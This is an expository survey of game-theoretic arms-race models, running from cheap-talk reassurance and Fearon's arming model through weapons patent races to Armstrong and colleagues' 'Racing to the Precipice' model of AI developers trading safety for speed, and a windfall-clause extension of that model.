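In Baliga and Sjöström's game, every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. A tough government would therefore gain by claiming to be mild, so governments will not all say truthfully whether they are tough or mild.

Baliga and Sjöström found a stranger arrangement that works, in which each government sends a dovish or hawkish message before deciding whether to arm. The toughest governments, which have the lowest costs of arming, send the dovish message, and so do the mildest. Those in between send the hawkish one. If the messages differ, both sides arm. If both are hawkish, neither side arms. If both are dovish, the mild governments hold back and the toughest arm.

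| | B is toughest (says dove) | B is in between (says hawk) | B is mild (says dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is toughest (says dove) | Both arm | Both arm | Only A arms |
| A is in between (says hawk) | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| A is mild (says dove) | Only B arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

The toughest governments say "dove" because they mean to arm anyway and want an unarmed rival. The mild ones say it because a hawkish message would usually start an arms race, which they badly want to avoid. Governments in the middle care most about doing the same as their rival, so they send the hawkish message, after which they always know what the rival will do and can match it. Their honesty also makes the dovish message worth believing. A mild government that hears "dove" knows its rival is either mild or one of the few toughest, so fear can no longer spread from the toughest governments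 to the mild ones through those in the middle.

If costs remain evenly spread and the loss remains 121, but the advantage from arming alone falls to 0.01, one government in 10,000 would arm whatever the other side does. Without talk, every government arms. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put 2.1 percent of governments in the toughest group, 0.5 percent in the middle and 97.4 percent in the mild group. In 95 percent of cases neither side arms, in 4 percent one arms alone, and in 1 percent both arm. A mild government with a cost of 50 loses 2.8 on average by saying "dove" and 49.8 by saying "hawk".

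When the advantage is back at 1 and one government in 100 always arms, talk is less effective. In 64 percent of cases neither side arms, and in 24 percent only one does. As governments that always arm become rarer, the chance that either side arms falls towards zero.

The arrangement is fragile. In the example with the smaller advantage, a middle government with a cost of 2.3 does better by saying "hawk" than by saying "dove" and then arming, but only by about 0.001. If such governments lied, the dovish message would lose its value. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and arms. Mild governments are also sometimes caught off guard. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, hostile governments must sometimes arm against unsuspecting rivals.

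They give historical examples of their types. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to end the battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race continued. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement, which he did not intend to keep, limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. These cases show that the strategies exist, but not that governments chose them for the reasons in the model, since anyone can label a leader a false dove after the event.

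Talk does not help in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström add that their results do not apply when striking first brings a large advantage. A state that wants to attack even a peaceful neighbour has to be deterred, because reassurance will not stop it.

Talk can also fail when governments are unsure which of the two games they are in. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied states that are uncertain about military technology rather than about each other's motives. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence does. Each state makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance. A state whose estimate clearly favours attack will arm. A state whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence fears that its rival's is less so and that the rival will arm, so it arms too. The same reasoning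 then applies to states with estimates still more favourable to defence. Under Acharya and Ramsay's conditions, neither state cooperates, even when both are certain that defence has the advantage.

Acharya and Ramsay prove that messages change nothing in several versions of this game. They explain the difference from Baliga and Sjöström's result by what each side is uncertain about. Governments with private costs want different things from a conversation and so choose different messages, but this variety is missing when both sides are guessing at the same fact. The proof does not cover all such games, and the conclusion requires that a state loses relatively little by arming against a peaceful rival. The value of diplomacy therefore depends on what the two sides do not know, and later models of technology races add uncertainty about a rival's capability.

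### Weapons that accumulate

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments decide only once whether to arm, and nobody ever uses the weapons. In Richardson's equations, arms accumulate, but states make no choices. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) combines choice and accumulation, and adds the option to attack. Two states start with no arms. In every period, each decides whether to build one unit, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. Units last forever. An attacker wins and takes the defender's territory if it has at least R times as many units as the defender, and loses otherwise.

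The states in the basic version know each other's motives perfectly. Each would attack if it could win, and each knows that about the other. The thing to fear is falling behind for a single period. Suppose both have a units. If one secretly builds another, it has a + 1, and the other is safe as long as a + 1 is less than Ra. Rearranging gives

a > 1 / (R − 1)

Two identical states therefore build to the smallest whole number above 1/(R − 1) and then stop.

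| Force ratio an attacker needs (R) | 1/(R − 1) | Units each side builds | Ratio if one then adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.09 |

If R is 1.5, neither state can safely stop at two units, because a rival that built a third would have exactly the ratio it needs to attack. Both can stop at three, since a fourth unit would give a ratio of only 1.33. The easier it is to attack, the more both sides build, and the level at which they can stop rises without limit as R approaches 1. Since a unit is whatever a state can add before its rival reacts, poor intelligence has the same effect as a technology that favours attack.

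The build-up in this model wastes money but keeps the peace, while a state that fails to build arms in the early periods loses everything. Fearon sees this as broadly in line with the Roman advice to prepare for war if you want peace. If conquest is worth less than the cost of the arms, however, neither state builds any.

States may also go to war before an arms race begins, to avoid its expected cost. In another version of the model, having more arms improves a state's odds of victory but doesn't guarantee it. The probability that a state with x units beats one with y is xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ), where m is the decisiveness of war. In one of Fearon's examples, raising m from 1 to 2 raises the stable level of arms from three units each to six. With m at 2, states that have three or fewer units each would rather fight at once, at even odds, than pay to build up to six. If they already have four or five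 each, they build up to six and stay at peace.

#### Unequal states

War becomes possible during the race itself when the states differ. Suppose one is greedy and the other a security seeker, and both know it. The security seeker wants to build if the greedy state might, but the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army that the other will match. If the greedy state never built, the security seeker would not need to either, and the greedy state would then be tempted to build. No pair of definite choices is stable, so in equilibrium each builds with some probability. Fearon interprets these probabilities as each side's uncertainty about the other leader's private inclinations, not as leaders choosing at random.

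He worked out five cases in which two units each would be stable. In all of them, there was at least a 97 percent chance that the security seeker would build a unit, the greedy state would not, and the race would end there. The peaceful state therefore usually ends up with more weapons than the aggressive one, so the size of an arsenal can be a misleading sign of a state's intentions. The total chance of war was between 0.2 and 1.5 percent, but in the rare races where both states built a first unit, the chance that war would follow ranged from 2 to 46 percent.

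When both states are greedy but one builds faster, the faster state builds once and attacks if its lead in speed is large enough. If the lead is smaller, both states build for certain at first, and it becomes uncertain who will build next only later in the race. The faster state ends up with more arms. Fearon describes this part of his analysis as preliminary.

#### Arms control and uncertain aims

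Fearon's conclusions about diplomacy differ sharply from Baliga and Sjöström's. In his basic game, talks cannot prevent a build-up, because below the stable level each side really would attack if it got ahead. If weapons cost money to maintain, talks might help states come down together from a higher level. For example, if a change in technology lowered the stable level from four units each to three, a state that cut its arms alone could face an attack, but the two could safely cut together. Talks could also improve inspection, which lowers the number of weapons needed.

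Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about motives. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, nearly all governments want peace, and they arm because they are unsure of each other. In Fearon's main model, identical states all want conquest and know this about each other. In a brief extension, Fearon assumed that each state knows only its own motives. The two states have one unit of arms each and would be stable at two each. Greedy states always build. Under the assumptions of his first unequal example, a security seeker also builds if it thinks its rival has more than about a 13 percent chance of being greedy.

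If that chance is high enough for everyone to build, a build-up reveals nothing, and suspicion does not change. In Kydd's game, by contrast, fear grows because some security seekers hold back, which makes those that build look worse by comparison. Better monitoring has a mixed effect as well. It shortens the time before a rival can react, which makes each round of building less expensive and gives a security seeker less reason to hold back. But it also lowers the level at which greedy states stop building.

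In all these models, from Jervis's stag hunt to Fearon's arms build-up, the danger is war or wasted money. None of them includes the risk of an accident with the weapon itself.

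## Races to invent a new weapon

In Fearon's arms build-up, every unit of arms is as good as any other, and a state gets ahead by owning more. A state can also get ahead by inventing a weapon that makes its rival's arsenal obsolete. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished quantitative races, in which states add more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. Koubi (1999) reports in *Military Technology Races* that research rose from less than 1 percent of the major powers' military spending before the Second World War to 11 to 13 percent after it.

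### More weapons or better ones

In 1904 Admiral John Fisher proposed that Britain build the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns that would outclass every existing warship, including Britain's own. By 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 Dreadnoughts to Germany's 9. The invention cut Britain's lead from more than two to one down to four to three. Samuel Huntington still thought Fisher was right, because other navies were already planning such ships. Over the next eight years, Germany's strength in Dreadnoughts never exceeded 64 percent of Britain's.

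The British navy had previously followed a more cautious rule of never being the first to introduce a ship that would make its existing ships obsolete, but quickly building its own if another navy did. This rule had nearly failed with ironclads, warships protected by metal armour. In May 1861 France had 15 built or under construction and Britain had 7. By 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13, close to the three-to-two advantage it had held before the race.

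Huntington concluded that qualitative races tend towards equality, because each invention starts a new race in which nobody is far ahead. He also thought that separate laboratories working on one problem usually solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but its first hydrogen weapon only ten months after the American one. Quantitative races, however, tend to leave one side clearly ahead, and the side about to fall behind may attack while it can. They also take a growing share of a country's money and men, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice.

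For these reasons Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely to lead to war. He favoured treaties that limit the number of weapons, and warned that a ban on testing intercontinental missiles could be disastrous if the two superpowers responded by building more aircraft and bases.

His historical evidence is weaker than it looks. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified his 12 completed races. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six that involved new types of weapon. But those five races ended in only two wars, one in the First World War and the other four in the Second. The naval race between Britain and Germany counts as peaceful because it slackened in 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

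Intriligator and Brito reached the opposite conclusion in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). In their model of a missile war, a qualitative race can make a crisis more dangerous, while large stocks of missiles protect against a rival's inventions. In the earlier example of missile planners, each side needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile destroys 0.5 missiles. With 200 missiles each, 100 survive. If better accuracy raises the figure from 0.5 to 0.9, only 20 survive, and a first strike starts to look attractive. If each side had owned 1,000 missiles, 500 would have survived before the improvement and 100 after it, which is still enough.

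Their conclusion depends on the war model, and the alternative models in *Arms Races and War Initiation* rarely produce a stable peace. Huntington was concerned with a build-up that exhausts and inflames two societies over years, whereas Intriligator and Brito were concerned with a crisis in which one side could disarm the other in a single strike. A new weapon that only replaces an old one may not increase the risk of such a strike, but a more accurate missile does. Istomin (2020) finds that clashes are most likely when uncertainties about several new technologies overlap, so a longer gap between inventions reduces the danger.

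### Patent races

None of this explains how hard states will try to invent the weapon, or what they do when a rival gets ahead. Economists had studied the same questions about companies in patent races. The companies spend money on research, and spending more raises their chance of a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the others get little or nothing.

In the earliest models, a firm could raise its chance of making a discovery at any given moment by spending more on research, but its past research did not improve that chance. No firm could be ahead, so researchers could not use these models to study how a firm would act if it fell behind.

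In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues assumed instead that experience improves a firm's chances, and found that a tiny head start could then decide the race. Suppose two firms would both lose money if they raced all the way to the discovery, but a firm with three years' experience would find it worth continuing even against an equally experienced rival. If one firm starts a month early, it will reach three years first and will not quit after that. Its rival, still a month short, would then lose money by continuing and would drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival drops out at once to avoid the expense.

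The argument fails if the laggard can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, so that a firm with less experience could finish the first stage before its rival by luck. They also considered firms that learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so that a laggard can catch up before the leader can respond. In both versions the firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and one drops out when the other gets far enough ahead. A laggard that can never become the favourite drops out even if it has a good chance of winning.

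Other models let firms choose how hard to work, so a firm that falls behind can slow down without quitting. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both increase their effort as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. Since the leader works harder, a lead tends to grow. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of Harris and Vickers's model, shows that falling behind can also discourage a competitor when the players start out unequal.

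Real laggards often behave differently. When the chip maker Transmeta introduced a processor that used very little power in 2000, Intel promised to match it within about a year. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, used this example to argue for a different account of research. In his model a firm's rate of discovery is

λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated, λ and γ measure how productive each of these is, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge has growing or shrinking returns. Take λ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and ψ = 1. A leader with 4 units of knowledge has a discovery rate of 0.2 a year before it does any more work, and a laggard with 1 unit has a rate of 0.05. The leader can afford to relax. Doraszelski found that the laggard eventually works harder than the leader, although it may do less at first if returns to knowledge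 are growing. The fiercest competition need not come when the two are level.

Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty*, a test of Harris and Vickers's model that shares their paper's title, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that a widening gap did not end competition. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), however, found that players made the most effort on average when tied.

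### A patent race between states

Koubi adapted the patent-race model to weapons because a state that loses a weapons race can't move into another line of business, as a company can, and has to live beside a better-armed rival. In the model, two states develop a weapon in three stages, and each can raise its chance of completing its current stage by spending more on research. A state that is behind can imitate the leader. The value of the finished weapon depends on whether the rival also has it, so finishing second still has value because it ends the rival's advantage.

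In a one-year example with invented numbers, a player can spend 50p² for a chance p of finishing, so a 20 percent chance costs 2 and a 60 percent chance costs 18. If finishing is worth S, the player's average net gain is pS − 50p², which is highest when p = S/100.

In a simple patent race, two firms compete for a patent worth 40, which they split equally if both finish this year. A firm whose rival has already finished has nothing left to win, so it spends nothing. If neither has finished and the rival has a chance q of finishing this year, the expected value of finishing is 40(1 − q) + 20q. Identical firms choose the same chance of finishing, and one third is the only value at which neither gains by changing its choice.

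If the prize is instead a weapon, a state gets 40 if it alone has the weapon and loses L if only its rival does. If both states have it, or neither does, each gets 0. When the rival has already finished, catching up is worth L. When neither has finished, finishing is worth 40(1 − q) + Lq, where q is the probability that the rival also finishes.

| | Patent | Weapon, L = 20 | Weapon, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
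| Chance each buys while neither has finished | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Cost of that chance | 5.6 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Chance the laggard buys after its rival finishes | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost of that chance | 0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |

After losing the race, the laggard spends more than before if the weapon is worth more as an answer to the rival's weapon than as an advantage over the rival, and less if it is worth more as an advantage. When L is 60, its spending rises by nearly 50 percent. When L is 20, its spending falls by almost two thirds. When L is exactly 40, it spends enough for a 40 percent chance of success whether or not the rival already has the weapon.

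In Koubi's three-stage race, two states start level. When one makes a breakthrough and moves to the next stage, the other faces the prospect of being left without the weapon and raises its spending above the leader's. If the extra spending works, the laggard catches up. The race then intensifies as the two states approach the end, because completing the last stage delivers the weapon, while completing an earlier one only allows a state to attempt the next.

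This ranking of leader and laggard is not a general law of weapons research. In an earlier model, from Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), spending also rises when the laggard catches up, but the leader outspends the laggard, as in most patent races. To predict how a rival will react to its next breakthrough, a government therefore needs to know what the rival stands to lose, not just the structure of the race.

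### The American and Soviet missile programmes

Koubi compared her model with the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union over missiles and missile defence. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which the United States began in the early 1980s, shows why the payoffs might resemble those in the last column. If the United States had built a missile shield, much of the Soviet nuclear arsenal would have lost its value. The Soviet Union would then have had a strong reason to build its own shield, even after losing the race.

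American spending in those years is consistent with an intense technological race. Between 1981 and 1987 the defence budget rose by 38 percent in real terms, from $225.1 billion to $311.6 billion, while spending on military research doubled from $21.0 billion to $42.0 billion. But the research figures cover every kind of weapon, and a government rearming for other reasons might also have favoured research.

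The history of nuclear weapons fits the sequence of breakthrough and catching up. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the atomic bomb but only ten months behind on the hydrogen weapon, and Huntington judged that the two countries were level in long-range missiles by 1957. The gap could have closed because the laggard surged after each breakthrough, but Huntington's explanation was that two equally good groups of scientists were working on the same problem at a steady pace.

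Research budgets could in principle distinguish these accounts, since only Koubi's requires the laggard to spend more after a breakthrough. But a researcher has to establish who was ahead each year without looking at the spending. Otherwise any jump in a budget can count as a laggard's surge or a final sprint, and the test cannot disprove the model. Soviet research budgets were also secret, and there are only a few breakthroughs to examine in one pair of rivals. A match with this history makes the model plausible but is weak evidence that other rivals would behave the same way.

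### Knowing where the rival stands

Koubi assumed, for simplicity, that each state knows how far the other has got and that neither expects its own spending to change the other's. The second assumption did not hold for the British navy, whose old rule about new ships was to hold back inventions because it expected rivals to copy them. A leader that foresees the laggard's surge may likewise delay or hide a breakthrough.

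The first assumption matters less than it seems to because, as Koubi remarks, a mistaken belief about the rival can produce the same race. In the example with L at 60, a state that wrongly believes its rival has finished spends 18 instead of 12.5. If the rival takes this increase as a sign of progress, it has a reason to spend more too, and the race can speed up even though neither state has discovered anything.

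Such mistakes are common. In 1909 Britain built four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly exceeding its announced programme. In 1914 German planners believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while French planners believed that the German army was larger by 134,000. Each side could partly see the army it was estimating, and a laboratory is easier to hide. In Koubi's model a race that speeds up by mistake wastes money, but in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where states trade safety for speed, a race can also end in a shared disaster.

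## The 2013 "racing to the precipice" model of AI developers

States in Koubi's model speed up by spending more on research. In *Racing to the Precipice*, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in October 2013, each AI development team has a fixed capability and can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how far teams would cut safety, depending on how much they know about themselves and each other. They were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own capability or anyone else's.

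### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete precautions. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 and a safety level of 1 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 0.9 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.7.

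The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect these odds. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team does not care who builds a safe AI, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

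Complete safety always lowers a team's score by 1 point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. When µ is 0.5, the best possible team scores −0.5 if it is completely safe, and loses to a team with no capability and no precautions, which scores 0. When µ is 10, two teams are within a point of each other in only 19 percent of races, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins. Adding 5 to every team's capability would not change any team's decisions, because only the differences in capability matter. A low µ therefore describes closely matched teams, which may all be highly capable.

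### When nobody knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where teams do not know their own capability was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew what money and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by 0.01. It now also wins the races in which it would have trailed the best rival by less than 0.01, and the chance of such a race is 0.01/µ, however many rivals there are. Each of these extra wins is worth s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous. This matters only if the team wins, so it costs 0.01 × 1/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

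se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that starts from complete safety and cuts its safety level by 0.01 gains 0.005 in expected payoff from a better chance of winning and loses 0.002 from the added risk of disaster, so it cuts. As every team's safety falls, winning is worth less, and at a safety level of 0.4 the gain is only 0.002. The teams stop there, with a 60 percent risk of disaster. With only two teams, the loss from the first cut is 0.005, as large as the gain, so both stay completely safe.

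Competition alone therefore does not drive safety to zero. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team that spends nothing on safety is racing to take over a world worth nothing, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable world.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A weak team now has less reason to be careful than a strong one. With µ = 2 and one rival, a team with capability 0.5 expects to win 25 percent of the time, and a team with capability 1.5 expects to win 75 percent. A cut in safety does harm only if the team making it wins, so the weak team expects a third as much harm from the same cut.

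A cut also overtakes more rivals than before. Stronger teams take more precautions, which brings their scores closer to those of weaker teams. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 passes rivals that are up to 0.01/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. For a team with capability x, the gain from a cut equals the cost when

se(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

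If safety is proportional to capability, the solution is

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so the team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25 and the team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75.

The strongest team still wins, and its capability averages nµ/(n + 1). If µ is no higher than en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is

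1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3, its safety level averages 2/3, and the risk is 33 percent. If µ is higher, the strongest teams reach complete safety and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ).

### When everyone knows every capability

Here the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. Suppose the best team chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team must go below s − Δ, so a win would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the best team win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as

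s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The best team therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if the gap is 0.2, and is completely safe if the gap is 1 or more.

The gap averages µ/(n + 1), so when µ is below e the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is above e, some leaders have more of a lead than they need for complete safety, and the formula gains a term:

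1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent. The table compares the three cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
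| 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0% | 67% | 2% |

### Knowledge as a hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information. A team that doesn't know its position in the race has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in, but a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can lower its safety level in response.

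If teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With n teams, this quickly becomes rare as µ grows, and the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If all capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however strong they are, so the risk falls only in proportion to 1/µ. When µ is 10, public knowledge is therefore about seven times as dangerous as private knowledge.

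Low enmity can change whether public or private capabilities are safer. Halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level when capabilities are public. When they are private and there are two teams, the divisor en − e + 1 falls only from 2 to 1.5, so safety rises by a third.

In the last row of the table, the two teams barely mind losing, yet the risk is 67 percent when each team knows only its own capability. A team with no capability expects to lose, so it loses nothing by dropping its precautions. A slightly stronger team would not mind losing to a careful rival, but it does mind losing to one whose AI is almost certain to cause a disaster. It cuts its own safety just enough to stay ahead, which gives the next most capable team a reason to do the same. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, fear spreads in much the same way from a few hostile governments to all the others. When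 capabilities are public, a strong team can see that its rival is too far behind to bother competing, so it stays careful.

These results are hard to turn into advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance as a lower bound on what real states know, since a state usually has some idea of how to build a new technology. Teams that already have information can't return to ignorance, the safest column of the table. The remaining choice, between private and public knowledge, depends on enmity and µ, and an outsider can measure neither. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when both are low and keep their knowledge secret when either is high. But they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree on a safer race.

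Sharing discoveries gives rivals a team's technology, not only knowledge of how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing as one way to reduce enmity, but in their model it could also narrow the gap between teams. If the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level remains 0.6. If sharing closes the gap completely and any enmity remains, the winner takes no precautions. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. The models disagree because Gan's labs also share whatever they gain by going faster, so none can get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that cuts its safety keeps the whole advantage.

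### The number of teams

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the reason depends on what the teams know. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win. It therefore has less to lose by cutting safety, but doing so still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. When all capabilities are public, the danger rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. With µ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 in a field of two teams and 0.33 in a field of five.

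When capabilities are private, adding teams can make the race safer. Each team is less careful at any given capability because it has more rivals to beat. But the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two, and the danger comes from weak winners. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent, but with µ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If the teams in the µ = 5 case knew each other's capabilities, the risk would instead rise from 10 to 22 percent.

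Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is better than splitting them up. Splitting would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other. Gan's model supports the general conclusion through a different mechanism. With more labs, each may devote a smaller share of its computing power to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

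### How much depends on the assumptions

In their 2013 report, Armstrong and colleagues say that the model is simple but enough for useful insights. They were more careful in the abstract of the 2016 version, published in the journal *AI & Society*, where they say that the results suggest ways to make development safer if they also hold in more realistic models. Four of the model's simplifications matter most.

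#### The best score always wins

When two teams are equally capable and know it, the smallest cut in safety turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, so they undercut each other until no precautions are left. If luck also helped to decide the winner, a tiny cut would improve the odds only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the certain win a strong assumption, and they found that without this assumption, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is often safer than private knowledge.

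In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also say that top AI labs defy the model's predictions by regularly publishing results about their capabilities while still investing significantly in safety. This is weak evidence against the model, in which rivals take fewer precautions than they would without competition, but take none at all only when they are exactly level. A lab may also publish its results while hiding how soon it could finish.

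#### Every precaution costs the same

Subtracting s from c means that each step towards complete safety slows a team by the same amount. The size of that amount is only a choice of units, since doubling it would have the same effect on the results as halving µ. But the assumption that every step slows a team equally does matter, because developers will probably start with the precautions that slow them least. Suppose that a safety level of s subtracts s² points instead of s. Complete safety still subtracts 1 point, but the last few precautions now slow a team the most. With two uninformed teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the teams choose complete safety in the original model. Under the new assumption, they stop at a safety level of about 0.71, and the risk is 29 percent.

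In *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned the trade-off, arguing that safety and capability could reinforce each other if AI systems had to work closely with people for long periods. Customers might also reward careful firms. One reader replied that this makes little practical difference, because policy isn't needed where incentives already solve the problem and should concentrate on cases where safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to study those cases, but it does not show how common they are.

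*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the 2013 model among works arguing that racing involves sacrificing some safety for a competitive advantage. The model shows only that teams would often make this trade if they could.

#### The teams are alike

The teams differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity and draw their capabilities from the same range. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity, and vague information about capability, as possible refinements. Different levels of enmity are easy to add when capabilities are public. The leader's safety level, Δ/e, depends on when the second team would compete, so e is the second team's enmity. A leader with a gap of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6 if the second team's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1. The leader's own enmity has no effect, so policies that make the leader friendlier would do nothing, while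 reassuring the second team could make the leader's AI safer.

#### Each team moves once

Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly, then responds to the others' reductions, until the teams reach equilibrium. Their equations solve directly for the equilibrium and do not model this process.

One can add a simple ratchet to the model. The five uninformed teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, start with complete safety. In each round, every team chooses the safety level that would be best for it if the others kept their current levels.

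| Round | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 60% |

Each round covers half of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, and each team's average payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

These teams are as short-sighted as the governments in Richardson's equations. A team that expected the others to match its first cut in safety would see no benefit in making it. In a race that lasts for years, teams could also punish a rival for cutting safety, or become more careful after a near miss. The model leaves out all of this because each team moves only once. Later models such as *To regulate or not* let developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round.

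### Sharing the winner's gains

Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three information cases. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a more specific method, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, AI firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes.

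Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge, and let d be donation enmity, which measures how much they dislike the way the donation is spent. If d is 0, a firm values the donated money as highly as money it keeps, and if d is 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 1 − τd to the winner. A loser gets (1 − τ)e less than that, because only the part of the prize that the winner keeps gives the loser anything to resent. Dividing the loser's shortfall by the winner's payoff gives an effective enmity of

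e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Firms choose their safety levels as if this were their real enmity. Bova and colleagues use a standard example with two firms, e = 0.5, µ = 2 and public capabilities. The table gives the results when d is 0.3.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

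When the firms pledge everything, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither has any reason to cut safety. The firms also do better on average, even though the winner gives away the whole prize, because they avoid disasters that would leave both with nothing. A full pledge raises their average payoff if d is below about 0.42. If d were 0.5, the pledge would give them 0.50 each, less than the 0.58 they get without a clause, and they would refuse to sign.

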